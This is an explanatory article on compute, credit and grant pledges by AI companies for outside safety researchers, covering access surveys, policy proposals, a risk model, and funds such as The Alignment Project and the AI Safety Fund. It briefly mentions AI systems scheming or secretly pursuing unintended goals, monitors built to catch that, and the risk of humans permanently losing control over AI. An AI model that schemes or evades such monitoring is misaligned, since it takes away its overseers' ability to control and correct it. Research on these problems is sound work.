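# Compute and funding pledges by AI developers for shared safety research

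## Why outside safety researchers lack computing power

Some AI developers, chip makers and cloud companies publicly promise computing power, usage credits or money to people who study AI safety and have few resources. Such a promise is a pledge, whether or not it is legally binding. Most recipients are outside researchers at universities, nonprofits and public institutes. They study how AI models fail, how to detect the failures and how to train models that fail less often. They do not work for the companies that build the leading models or have those companies' computers.

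Compute is the processing capacity used to train, run and study AI models, measured in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or in money. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw images but also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI. It points out that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, while a chip is a physical object that its owner can keep other people from using.

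### Heavy work and light work

Safety projects differ enormously in how much compute they need, and experiments that train a model from scratch are among the most demanding. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether removing documents about dangerous biology from the training text would keep a model ignorant of the subject even after someone tampered with it. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation, but to test it the team had to train whole models with and without the filter, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). One run took about 31 billion trillion arithmetic operations. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists a rated speed of 310 trillion operations per second for the A100, a common data-center GPU. At that speed, which real training does not reach, four A100s would need more than nine months for a single run. One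 comparison used five models, one unfiltered and four filtered in different ways.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, faced the same problem with smaller models. They tested when to introduce safety material, such as harmful passages rewritten with an explanation of the harm. They compared introducing it from the start, after 20% of the text, after 60%, and not at all. The best start time depended on how the finished model generates its answers. Each start time required training another model on 600 billion tokens (word fragments), because examining an existing model could not have answered the question.

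Long tests of agents are the other large expense. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results, and each step uses computation. *EarlyEval* (2026) measured the cost of software-engineering tests at several hundred dollars for one pass through a relatively cheap test set, and more than $2,200 for one pass through a longer set with the most expensive of three models. Developing a method can take dozens of passes. *Messier* (2026), a public collection of agent test results, includes runs that cost its own team about $10,000. These are tests of ability, but a safety test that monitors an agent through a long task has the same cost structure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average cost of one standard coding test had stayed roughly constant, although it had climbed into the thousands of dollars for some models.

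Plenty of other work needs little compute. Theorists need almost none, and someone who studies a small model, or adjusts a finished one with a little extra training, can often manage with a few GPUs. Sam and colleagues also did some of this lighter work, training simple classifiers to tell safe from harmful content using their models' internal activity. Releasing a finished model for free can make a line of such research possible. Google published its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024).

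### The size of the gap

The most quoted figures on academic AI researchers' access to hardware come from a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues in April 2024. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions replied. They could typically use four GPUs for days at a time for a project, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud machines. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. One reported waiting two to three days for a turn, and another said the waits grew much longer before deadlines.

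Fifty volunteers recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack are a small sample, but larger studies have found similar results. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 62% of the language-technology researchers surveyed had fewer than eight GPUs, and 2.2% had a thousand or more. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that accepted papers from 2022 to 2024 used a median of four GPUs, and that those that trained models from scratch used significantly more. The most recent count, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), covered 13,921 language-technology papers. Of the 2025 papers that reported how many GPUs they used, 35.9% used one or two and only 11.7% used nine or more.

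Chips have improved, and the median hardware setup in the papers that Chen and colleagues examined became nearly 14 times as powerful between 2020 and 2025, a growth of about 1.7 times a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The comparison is rough because the first figure describes single papers and the second a whole company, but such a large difference in growth rates quickly widens the gap in computing power.

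Companies now make nearly all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 from 2025, of which 87 came from industry, five from collaborations between industry and universities, and one from a university alone. This count favours industry because a training cost above one million dollars is enough to make a model "notable", according to the criteria in Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*. Hardware ownership, a measure without that bias, is also concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

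Lack of money explains much of the gap, but Besiroglu and colleagues add other causes. Large clusters need specialist engineers, whom universities seldom employ. Many industrial research groups belong to or partner with cloud companies, so they get computing power free or at a discount. Academics also study a wider range of questions, many of which don't need large clusters.

Governments fill part of the gap. In the United States, a pilot of the National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years (Allen and Taufer, 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*). In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a center to run a permanent version. But shared machines do not necessarily reach the researchers with the least computing power. On the national systems that Allen and Taufer describe, the most research-intensive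 universities accounted for about 71% of users between 2014 and 2023.

### Researchers who say compute is not the problem

A 2023 study by Micah Musser and co-authors seems to contradict all this. They surveyed AI researchers in the United States for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and found that compute was not the main constraint for most of them. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives the results in more detail. The survey ran mainly in June 2022 and drew 410 complete responses, two thirds of them from academics. 90% rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Over the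 previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute. Academics and industry researchers reported similar GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects.

Both findings can be true because the surveys covered different questions. Khandelwal and colleagues asked how much hardware people had and whether they were satisfied with it, while the Georgetown team asked what hindered their work. A researcher could want many more GPUs and still lose more time to the lack of a good engineer.

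Researchers also choose questions that fit the computers they have. A group with four GPUs will rarely propose to train a large model from scratch, so the project never appears among those it rejected. One respondent admitted to choosing projects that compute would not block, and added that "there are several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas." Gelles and colleagues raise this kind of self-selection. It would also help explain why the heaviest users of compute worried most about getting enough, especially those in academia. Compute shortages had led 76% of all respondents to revise projects at least sometimes, which suggests that compute does matter.

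The Georgetown survey is also limited by its age, since it closed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when long agent tests were not yet a routine expense. More recent evidence gives its result some support. Chen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in reported hardware was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank. But citations are a poor measure of a safety experiment's value, and a study of published papers leaves out the experiments that nobody could afford to run.

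A shortage of compute seems to severely limit a minority of projects, including pretraining experiments and repeated agent tests, but only slightly limit the rest. None of these surveys looked at safety researchers separately, so any estimate of how many of them are in the same position would be a guess.

### What a company can transfer

A company that wants to help can offer four things, which are not equivalent even at the same dollar value.

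A cash grant costs the giver its full face value and leaves the recipient the most freedom. It can pay salaries, which the Georgetown respondents would have put first, or buy hardware outright, which is cheaper than renting over long periods. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a machine with eight A100s costs under $200,000 to own and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government could usefully provide, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose compute. One argued that officials are bad at predicting what researchers need and should let them decide.

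Machine time means hours on a cluster that the company owns or rents. It lets the recipient train and alter models, which four GPUs cannot support. But it doesn't include staff to run the machines. Moving a project to an unfamiliar system takes skilled labor, and someone has to repair the damage when hardware fails during long runs. How much the company gives up by donating machine time depends on what else it could have used the machines for.

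A usage credit is a prepaid allowance for a company's models or cloud machines. Recipients cannot exchange credits for cash, so they cannot use them to pay a research assistant, and credits that fit no project may go unspent. Model credits suit agent tests, where the main expense is sending a model thousands of requests. The company announces the credits at list price but pays only what it costs to answer the requests, which is less whenever the list price includes a margin.

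The fourth kind of transfer is access to models and their internals. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) includes in "access" the ability to interact with a model's inner workings as well as its answers. A researcher who can see a model's weights and internal activity can study how it arrives at an answer, and can modify it to see what changes. A grant cannot buy this access to a closed model, since only the developer can provide it. Stanford HAI found that developers did not release the training code for 80 of 95 notable models from 2025. Providing access may take few of the developer's chip-hours, but it takes staff time and carries the risk of theft, leaks or embarrassing findings. Reuel and colleagues have good reason to treat the provision of compute and third-party access to models as separate problems, since full access to a very large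 model is of little use to someone without the hardware to run it.

### Why the price of a spare hour varies

A company pays for its chips whether or not it uses them, so lending one when demand is low costs little beyond electricity and some staff time. When demand is high, the company could use that chip to serve a paying customer or speed up work on its next model, so lending it means giving up that revenue or progress.

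This argument rests on how fixed costs work, not on measurements of idle hours, but it suggests that companies can most easily give away scattered hours that they can take back at short notice. Those hours suit small jobs that can stop and restart. A pretraining experiment needs many chips together for days or weeks, which is much more likely to conflict with the company's own plans. Spare capacity can also change over years. A company that has just opened a data center may have room to spare, but it may have none once its customers or its own training runs have filled the building.

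### Safety research as a public good

A public good, such as street lighting, benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, and one party can use it without leaving less for others. A published safety method is close to a public good. Once a university group publishes a way to detect a certain kind of deception in a model, every developer can use it, including those that paid nothing towards it.

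Developers tend to spend too little on shared safety research because they all benefit from it, whoever pays. Suppose a project costs $1 million and would be worth $400,000 to each of five developers. It is worth doing, since together they would gain $2 million. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose $600,000, and each does better if another pays, so all five may wait even if they favor the research. Formal models of giving describe this problem precisely and show when an outside gift changes total funding.

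Companies do have private reasons to publish research, including recruitment and a reputation for technical skill, and a safety method may protect a developer's own product well enough to pay for itself. Besiroglu and colleagues nevertheless list safety, robustness and the interpretation of large models among the subjects that industry can reasonably be expected to neglect, and they want publicly provided compute to go to those subjects first. A company that lends its chips for such work gives up computing power it could have used itself, and if the recipient publishes, the company's competitors get the result for free.

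## Three views of voluntary pledges

A pledge is one possible way around this problem, because a company volunteers to pay for research its competitors will also use. People who follow AI policy disagree about how much to rely on such offers. Some expect voluntary sharing to spread because it also benefits the company that shares. Others think pledges mainly serve the giver. A third group wants safety research to have resources that no developer can take away. Most of their writing is argument, in company announcements, essays and policy proposals, and many of the writers have a stake in the answer.

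### Voluntary sharing works

In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute created to fund independent research. OpenAI explained in its announcement of the grant, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, why a developer would pay for work it doesn't control.

Part of the explanation is comparative advantage, which in economics means being able to do a job while giving up less than others would. OpenAI thinks that labs are uniquely placed to do research that depends on the most advanced models and a lot of compute, but that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage". Suppose a lab's team could finish either six large experiments or three theory papers in a year, while a university team could finish either one experiment or two papers. The lab's team is better at both, but it gives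 up two experiments for each paper, while the university team gives up only half of one. The two therefore get more done if the lab runs experiments and pays the university for theory. The fund's subjects fit this pattern. They include computational complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, and a lab's chips are of little help with most of these.

OpenAI also wants outside work to be uncorrelated with its own, in case today's main methods fail on much stronger models. If those methods have a 60% chance of failing, a second team that uses them will fail in the same cases. A team with an unrelated approach that is just as likely to fail would cut the chance of both failing to 36%. Even an unrelated approach with a 70% chance of failing would cut it to 42%, so a lab can have good reason to fund ideas it considers worse than its own. So the lab shouldn't choose the projects,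 because it would tend to pick ones that resemble its own work. OpenAI says its grant does not influence the fund's selection process.

This is a good argument for giving money to theorists, but a weaker one for giving compute to people who want to run large experiments, since OpenAI considers such experiments the labs' own strength.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest account of how one company's generosity would spread to its rivals. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, calls the process a "Race to the Top". Once a company publishes a safety method, others can adopt it. A company known for a responsible practice also attracts people who care about that practice. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of such a practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did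 so. After a few recruits have done this, he reports, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because no one coordinates it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then announced that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Altman added that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, so it may have been moving in that direction anyway. By November, Amodei wrote, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators.

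That exchange was about access for evaluators, but the same mechanism could work for compute. The developer that loses $600,000 by paying alone for a $1 million project would gain overall if the gift also attracted recruits and customers worth more than the $600,000. Its rivals might then make their own gifts to compete for the same people.

Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He likes the recruiting story but worries that candidates will praise whatever Anthropic is known for in order to fit in, and so mislead other companies about what attracts people. His main objection applies less to shared research, because a company can lend out chips without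 having the best model, and a chip maker or cloud company can do it without building frontier models at all.

### Pledges mainly serve the giver

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, grants that Amodei believes what he writes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) worries about what happens to sincere promises once they become expensive to keep. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf thinks it puts its commercial ambitions before its fears. He expects the company to revise its proposals if they interfere with those ambitions. He also points out that Anthropic already does the testing and auditing it wants the government to require, so the rules would give it an advantage.

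Karpf's most detailed example is the outside evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them and threatens heavy fines. A company that invites its own evaluators faces no such threat. He also sees a problem with pay, because he keeps seeing advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000. If evaluators have the same skills, sit in the same office and earn a fifth as much, he expects them to apply for those jobs eventually. If they earn as much as the staff, he argues, the money will come from funders with a large interest in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the company collapsed in 2001.

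Infocom, a Greek news site, reports a post by Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere. He argued that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could protect their lead, because those labs would set the rules and standards for the rest of the market. Gomez competes with them, so he has an interest here too. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes a similar charge about Anthropic, comparing the company to brand-name drug companies that design an approval process so costly that cheap generics never reach the market.

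Competition can also weaken a promise that everyone involved wants to keep. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more safety tests. The testers told the company that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez explains that each week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI had changed its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

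These critics are writing about evaluators, regulation and the speed of development, so they should not be counted as critics of donated compute. A separate argument against donated compute is that it makes researchers dependent on the donor. A researcher who works on a company's chips is in a similar position to Karpf's evaluators. The company can end the arrangement, and the researcher may want a renewal or a job, so the researcher has reason to avoid projects that could embarrass the company. If most recipients build their methods around one developer's models and tools, those may also become the standard in the field, which is roughly what Gomez fears from regulation.

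Pledges may also cost companies little, especially pledges of idle hours or of credits counted at list price. Even cash grants are small next to what developers spend on compute. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan cites Anthropic's share-sale filing, which reports compute and infrastructure expense of $5.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, OpenAI's $7.5 million grant would pay for about three hours. The two figures come from different companies, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale, but a developer could make many grants of this size without slowing its own work.

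A company that gives for the sake of its reputation may still fund excellent research. Self-interest becomes a problem when it changes what recipients study or publish, when it ends the support early, or when the publicity leads governments to believe they don't need to act.

### Resources that do not depend on developers' goodwill

If companies can withdraw their offers, researchers could get compute from governments instead, or the law could make developers provide it.

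The case for public computing is older than the recent pledges. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) recommended in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that government funding bodies substantially increase their spending on computing power for academics. The team included several people from OpenAI, including Brundage. They wanted academics to be able to verify companies' claims about their systems, and doubted that outsiders could study large AI systems impartially without resources like industry's. They compared AI with air travel, where passengers trust aircraft because of the laws, norms and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than because of manufacturers' publicity. Public machines would let researchers check a developer's claims without needing permission to use the developer's own machines.

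A US law that took effect in January 2021 created a task force to plan the National AI Research Resource, and the pilot opened in January 2024. GovAI, an AI policy research organization, commented on the task force's interim report and recommended more review for projects that use larger amounts of compute, because models developed on public machines can also be dangerous.

Britain has its own AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025. In 2024 a newly elected government shelved £500 million that its predecessor had promised for the program, but in January 2025 it promised to expand the program's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. Researchers who use public computing do not need developers' goodwill, but their access depends on government funding decisions.

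The European Union also owns supercomputers. The International Center for Future Generations (ICFG) argues that the EU should stop trying to train competitive general-purpose models on them, and should instead use them partly for compute-intensive research on understanding and controlling advanced AI.

Public machines are still far smaller than the developers' own, so some people want to require developers to devote a share of theirs to safety research. The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers monitoring and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no amount of compute for safety research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the law to set one. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies use a minimum of perhaps 25% of their compute for "transparent" safety research and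 perhaps 70% for serving customers, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. A company could also meet the safety requirement by donating to outside safety nonprofits, so donations that are now voluntary would count toward a legal obligation.

"Transparent" means that the company publishes the results and, with some approved exceptions, the code. The rule exists because much research makes models both safer and more capable, and an auditor would struggle to decide which label an experiment deserves. If the company has to publish, the auditor can mostly check that it did. A company that used its safety share for capability research would pay for all of it and hand the benefits to its competitors. However, Lifland and colleagues expect companies to keep their best code and algorithms out of experiments that they must publish, which could make the safety work less relevant to the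 models that matter. They would therefore start with a share of about 5%, which is small enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked.

Other proposals differ in what triggers the requirement and how strict it is. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit now to devoting 25% of their compute to safety once models score 205 on the ECI, a capability index. The 25% figure is based on a loose analogy to the share of a nuclear plant's capital costs that goes to safety. The Institute for Progress (IFP) prefers incentives that would give companies a reason to move resources into safety or new applications if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold.

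Any such rule requires information about how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore wants companies to report regularly how they divide their compute and outside auditors to check the reports. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a process in which a company logs every job on its chips, classifies each by whether it advances capabilities, and publishes the totals. In their hypothetical example, 64% of compute goes to capability research and 4% to other research. They would cap capability research at 15%, and they roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) by a year.

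Larsen and Dean also point out that verified reports could make a "race to the top" possible, because rivals and the public could trust a company that said it was holding back. Audits could thus help voluntary commitments as well as compulsory ones, but such verified reports do not exist yet. According to Gan, Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety relies on best-effort labels from a single week in 2026.

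### Gan's model of where the compute should come from

Compute for safety research has to come from something else, and Gan built a mathematical model to compare the options. The model contains one frontier lab and a regulator. The lab divides its compute among three uses: capability research (x), safety research (s) and serving customers (i). The shares always add up to one:

x + s + i = 1

The model initially allocates 50% of compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Extra safety compute can therefore come from customers or capability research. Gan calls these funding sources, although the model contains no prices and the "funding" is compute.

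The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. If the regulator does nothing, this takes 18 months. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At any moment, the risk per month is

risk per month = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly risk from having a model of a given capability in use, and k is the risk from each step up in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and every increase of about 0.69 in S halves all later risk. H is the sum of the monthly risk over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Without intervention, H is about 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

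Safety research has diminishing returns in this model. At the starting shares, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab can learn from models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The regulator tries to minimize the probability of catastrophe, but no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose only a fixed amount of service. In the main case, that amount is 11.5% of the value they would have received during the takeoff period. Because the value of service grows with the square root of compute, customers can give up about 22% of their compute for an 11.5% loss. Their share of compute falls from 45% to 35.2%, and the safety share rises to 14.8%. If the lab keeps those shares constant, the probability of catastrophe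 falls from 75% to about 58%.

The lab does better if it uses the same allowance early. In the best customer-funded plan that Gan tested, the lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Knowledge gained early reduces all the risk that follows. Customers also lose less from early cuts, because models are still weaker and the lab has fewer chips. With this timing, the probability falls from 75% to 51%. In a second version, which starts from 25%, it falls to 14%.

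Taking the compute from capability research instead slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. In the main case, each unit moved this way removes 25% more risk than a unit taken from customers. But it also delays the end of the takeoff period, when the chips used for capability research become free for other work. If customers could use most of those chips, they lose a lot from the delay, and they would lose less if the compute were taken from them in the first place. In the main case, this is true only if the customer share after the takeoff is above 63.5%.

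A lab that already spends heavily on capability research gives up less by slowing down. In the model, taking compute from research is the better choice once research has more than about 64% of the total, regardless of how much customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

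These percentages rest on assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues, who chose numbers "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain. They also guessed that good regulation could reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would produce that reduction, and also assumed the starting shares and how risk grows with capability. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore depends on the assumption that safety research works well. Gan also assumed that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In a variant where it continues, a constant rule with the same limit on lost service leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99.25%.

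The model doesn't include outside researchers either. It can help show what a developer or its customers give up when chips move to safety work, but not whether a university team would use those chips better than the lab's own staff.

It also leaves out rivals, which matter a great deal for voluntary pledges. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts three competing labs into a similar model, also with assumed inputs. If every lab must spend 25% of its compute on safety, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. A common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1%. When only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only partly, and the industry gets only part of that benefit. If the assumptions are roughly right, neither voluntary restraint by one company nor a required safety share alone is a good substitute for a common limit on capability research.

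### Four factual questions

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much power private companies should have. The rest depends on four questions that evidence could help answer.

Voluntary pledges can be judged by delivery, meaning the part of a pledge that the giver actually makes available. The case for compulsory shares is weaker if companies deliver in full even when chips are scarce. If they cut back whenever their own needs grow, Karpf's general worry applies to compute as well. Public programs also need to be judged by delivery, as the British reversal shows.

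Developers' motives for offering resources can affect the conditions they attach. A company that wants to impress recruits may be willing to let researchers study and publish whatever they like, while one that wants favorable findings will not be. The conditions are easier to observe than the motives, and they matter more to the recipient.

The additionality of a transfer is the increase in total shared research that would not have happened without it. OpenAI says its grant allows the fund to support more projects, but other funders might respond by giving less, which economists call crowding out. A required share could also add less than it seems to if companies count work they would have done anyway.

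Take-up is the share of delivered resources that recipients use. It may be low because compute credits don't fit the work, or because a team has no engineer to run the machines. A company that sees its credits expire unused might improve the offer, or it might decide that outside researchers never needed the help and stop giving.

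## What developers have given to outside researchers

Companies usually announce how much they intend to give outside researchers, sometimes name the recipients, and rarely report how much they have paid. Most of the figures below come from the companies or from the funds they support, so they are better evidence of what companies promised than of what researchers received.

### The Alignment Project

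The Alignment Project, which received OpenAI's $7.5 million, is the best-documented example. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, opened the fund on July 30, 2025. According to the government's grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, the fund had £15 million and would typically give each project £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients could also get computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and private investors might fund ideas that could become products. Universities, nonprofits and companies could apply. The fund also welcomed newcomers to alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

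AWS was the only cloud company among the founding backers, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer. The others were public research bodies in Britain and Canada, along with philanthropic and private funders.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team ability, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted teams then worked with AISI on their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. About one in 13 applicants and 59% of shortlisted teams received grants.

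The government announced the first grants on February 20, 2026, according to a copy of its press release at Granted AI. By then, OpenAI, Microsoft and several public and philanthropic funders had joined and added £12 million between them, bringing the fund to £27 million. OpenAI's part was £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase and about a fifth of the total. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported that OpenAI had announced its contribution on February 19. AISI did not say in its announcement how much Anthropic, Microsoft or AWS had given, so the developers' combined share could be anything from a fifth to well over half.

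If the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, and OpenAI's money would cover about 12 grants of that size. OpenAI didn't have to build its own selection process, because AISI already had proposals that experts had reviewed. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer OpenAI's grant.

AISI describes three of the projects in detail. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue its own goals as little as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget.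 At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Its behavior follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

The Stanford team may need more than a few university GPUs to test its optimizer at a meaningful scale, but the economists can probably do most of their work without any. A fund that mainly offers cash, with optional compute, suits both.

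*The Alignment Project* has moved more slowly than the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) planned. AISI originally planned to notify applicants between November 5 and 19, 2025. The public announcement came three months later, though some teams may have heard before then. In February 2026, AISI said that applications for another round would open in the summer. By August, AISI was saying on the project's website that applications were closed and that a similar program in 2026 was unlikely, although it expected to run other academic grants. It gave no reason. By early December 2026, the funded projects had been public for less than ten months, too short a time to judge most of them by their results.

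### Nvidia's pledge to Britain

Nvidia has promised much more, but on much vaguer terms. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reported that on October 14, 2026, the chip maker pledged $250 million worth of computing to Britain over five years, for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Because the donation is computing, none of it can pay salaries. The whole Alignment Project is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate in OpenAI's announcement, so Nvidia's $50 million a year is more than that fund has awarded in total.

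Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that reserving a cloud machine with eight A100s for five years costs about $650,000. At that price, the $250 million pledge would pay for roughly 385 machines, or about 3,000 chips. At their rated speed, 3,000 A100s could complete one of the *Deep Ignorance* training runs in a little over nine hours, compared with more than nine months on four. The true figures will differ because prices have changed since the estimate and Nvidia will presumably supply newer chips. Even a tenth of that capacity would let British researchers run experiments that very few academics can run now.

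The allocation will determine how much of this compute reaches safety researchers who lack it. NVIDIA says that most will go to the wider British safety and security community. A smaller part will support work at Imperial College London and two new research labs: BOLD, led by the University of Oxford, and SOFAIR, led by University College London. The company has not given an amount for any of them or said who will choose the other recipients. It will pay British cloud companies in its partner program to supply the computing, but had not settled the companies, technical design or commercial terms when it announced the donation. It also did not explain how it valued the donation at $250 million. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcomed the donation in the same release without adding any terms.

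Nvidia says that researchers must use all the compute for agent safety and security. But BOLD develops AI systems that learn and adapt, and SOFAIR explores new open-source architectures, and either kind of work could make AI more capable as well as safer. Some of the research will use Nvidia's own software for running agents securely. The donation may still produce very useful safety research, but not all of the $250 million of compute will necessarily go toward it.

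### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is older and smaller, and has existed long enough for its spending to be assessed. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the fund at more than $10 million. Part of that came from philanthropists, including the Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund at first.

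The first grants followed in April 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, only research on deployed versions of leading models qualified, so outside teams could not use the money to study models before their release.

The next call for proposals closed in January 2025, according to an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. In June, Meridian announced that it was closing down, and the Forum took over the fund. On December 11, nearly 11 months after the deadline, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research, a safety lab, received money to build monitors that detect when an agent is scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The monitors have access only to the agent's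 actions, not its internal activity. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

The fund has therefore granted at least $5 million in addition to its first-round spending, for which the Forum's announcements give no total. The Forum says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks, but has not said how much is left or when it will spend it.

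It is also hard to tell who paid what. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) used tax data to report one payment, $1 million from OpenAI's nonprofit to the fund in 2024.

The change of manager matters because the Forum belongs to the companies whose models the grantees study. In The Alignment Project, a government institute separates the developers from the researchers. Until Meridian closed, it did the same for the AI Safety Fund, but now an association of the donors manages the money. There is no sign that this has led to timid choices of projects, and several of the 11 look for dangerous abilities or behavior in the kind of product the donors make. But researchers who want another grant now have to ask the developers' own association.

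### Larger promises with little set aside for safety

Some recent pledges are much larger than these funds, but it is unclear how much of the money will support safety research. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns 26% of OpenAI, pledged $25 billion in October 2025 for health and "AI resilience". In March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion that year on these and other causes. Its resilience program includes model safety, but also safer tools for young people and preparation for biological threats.

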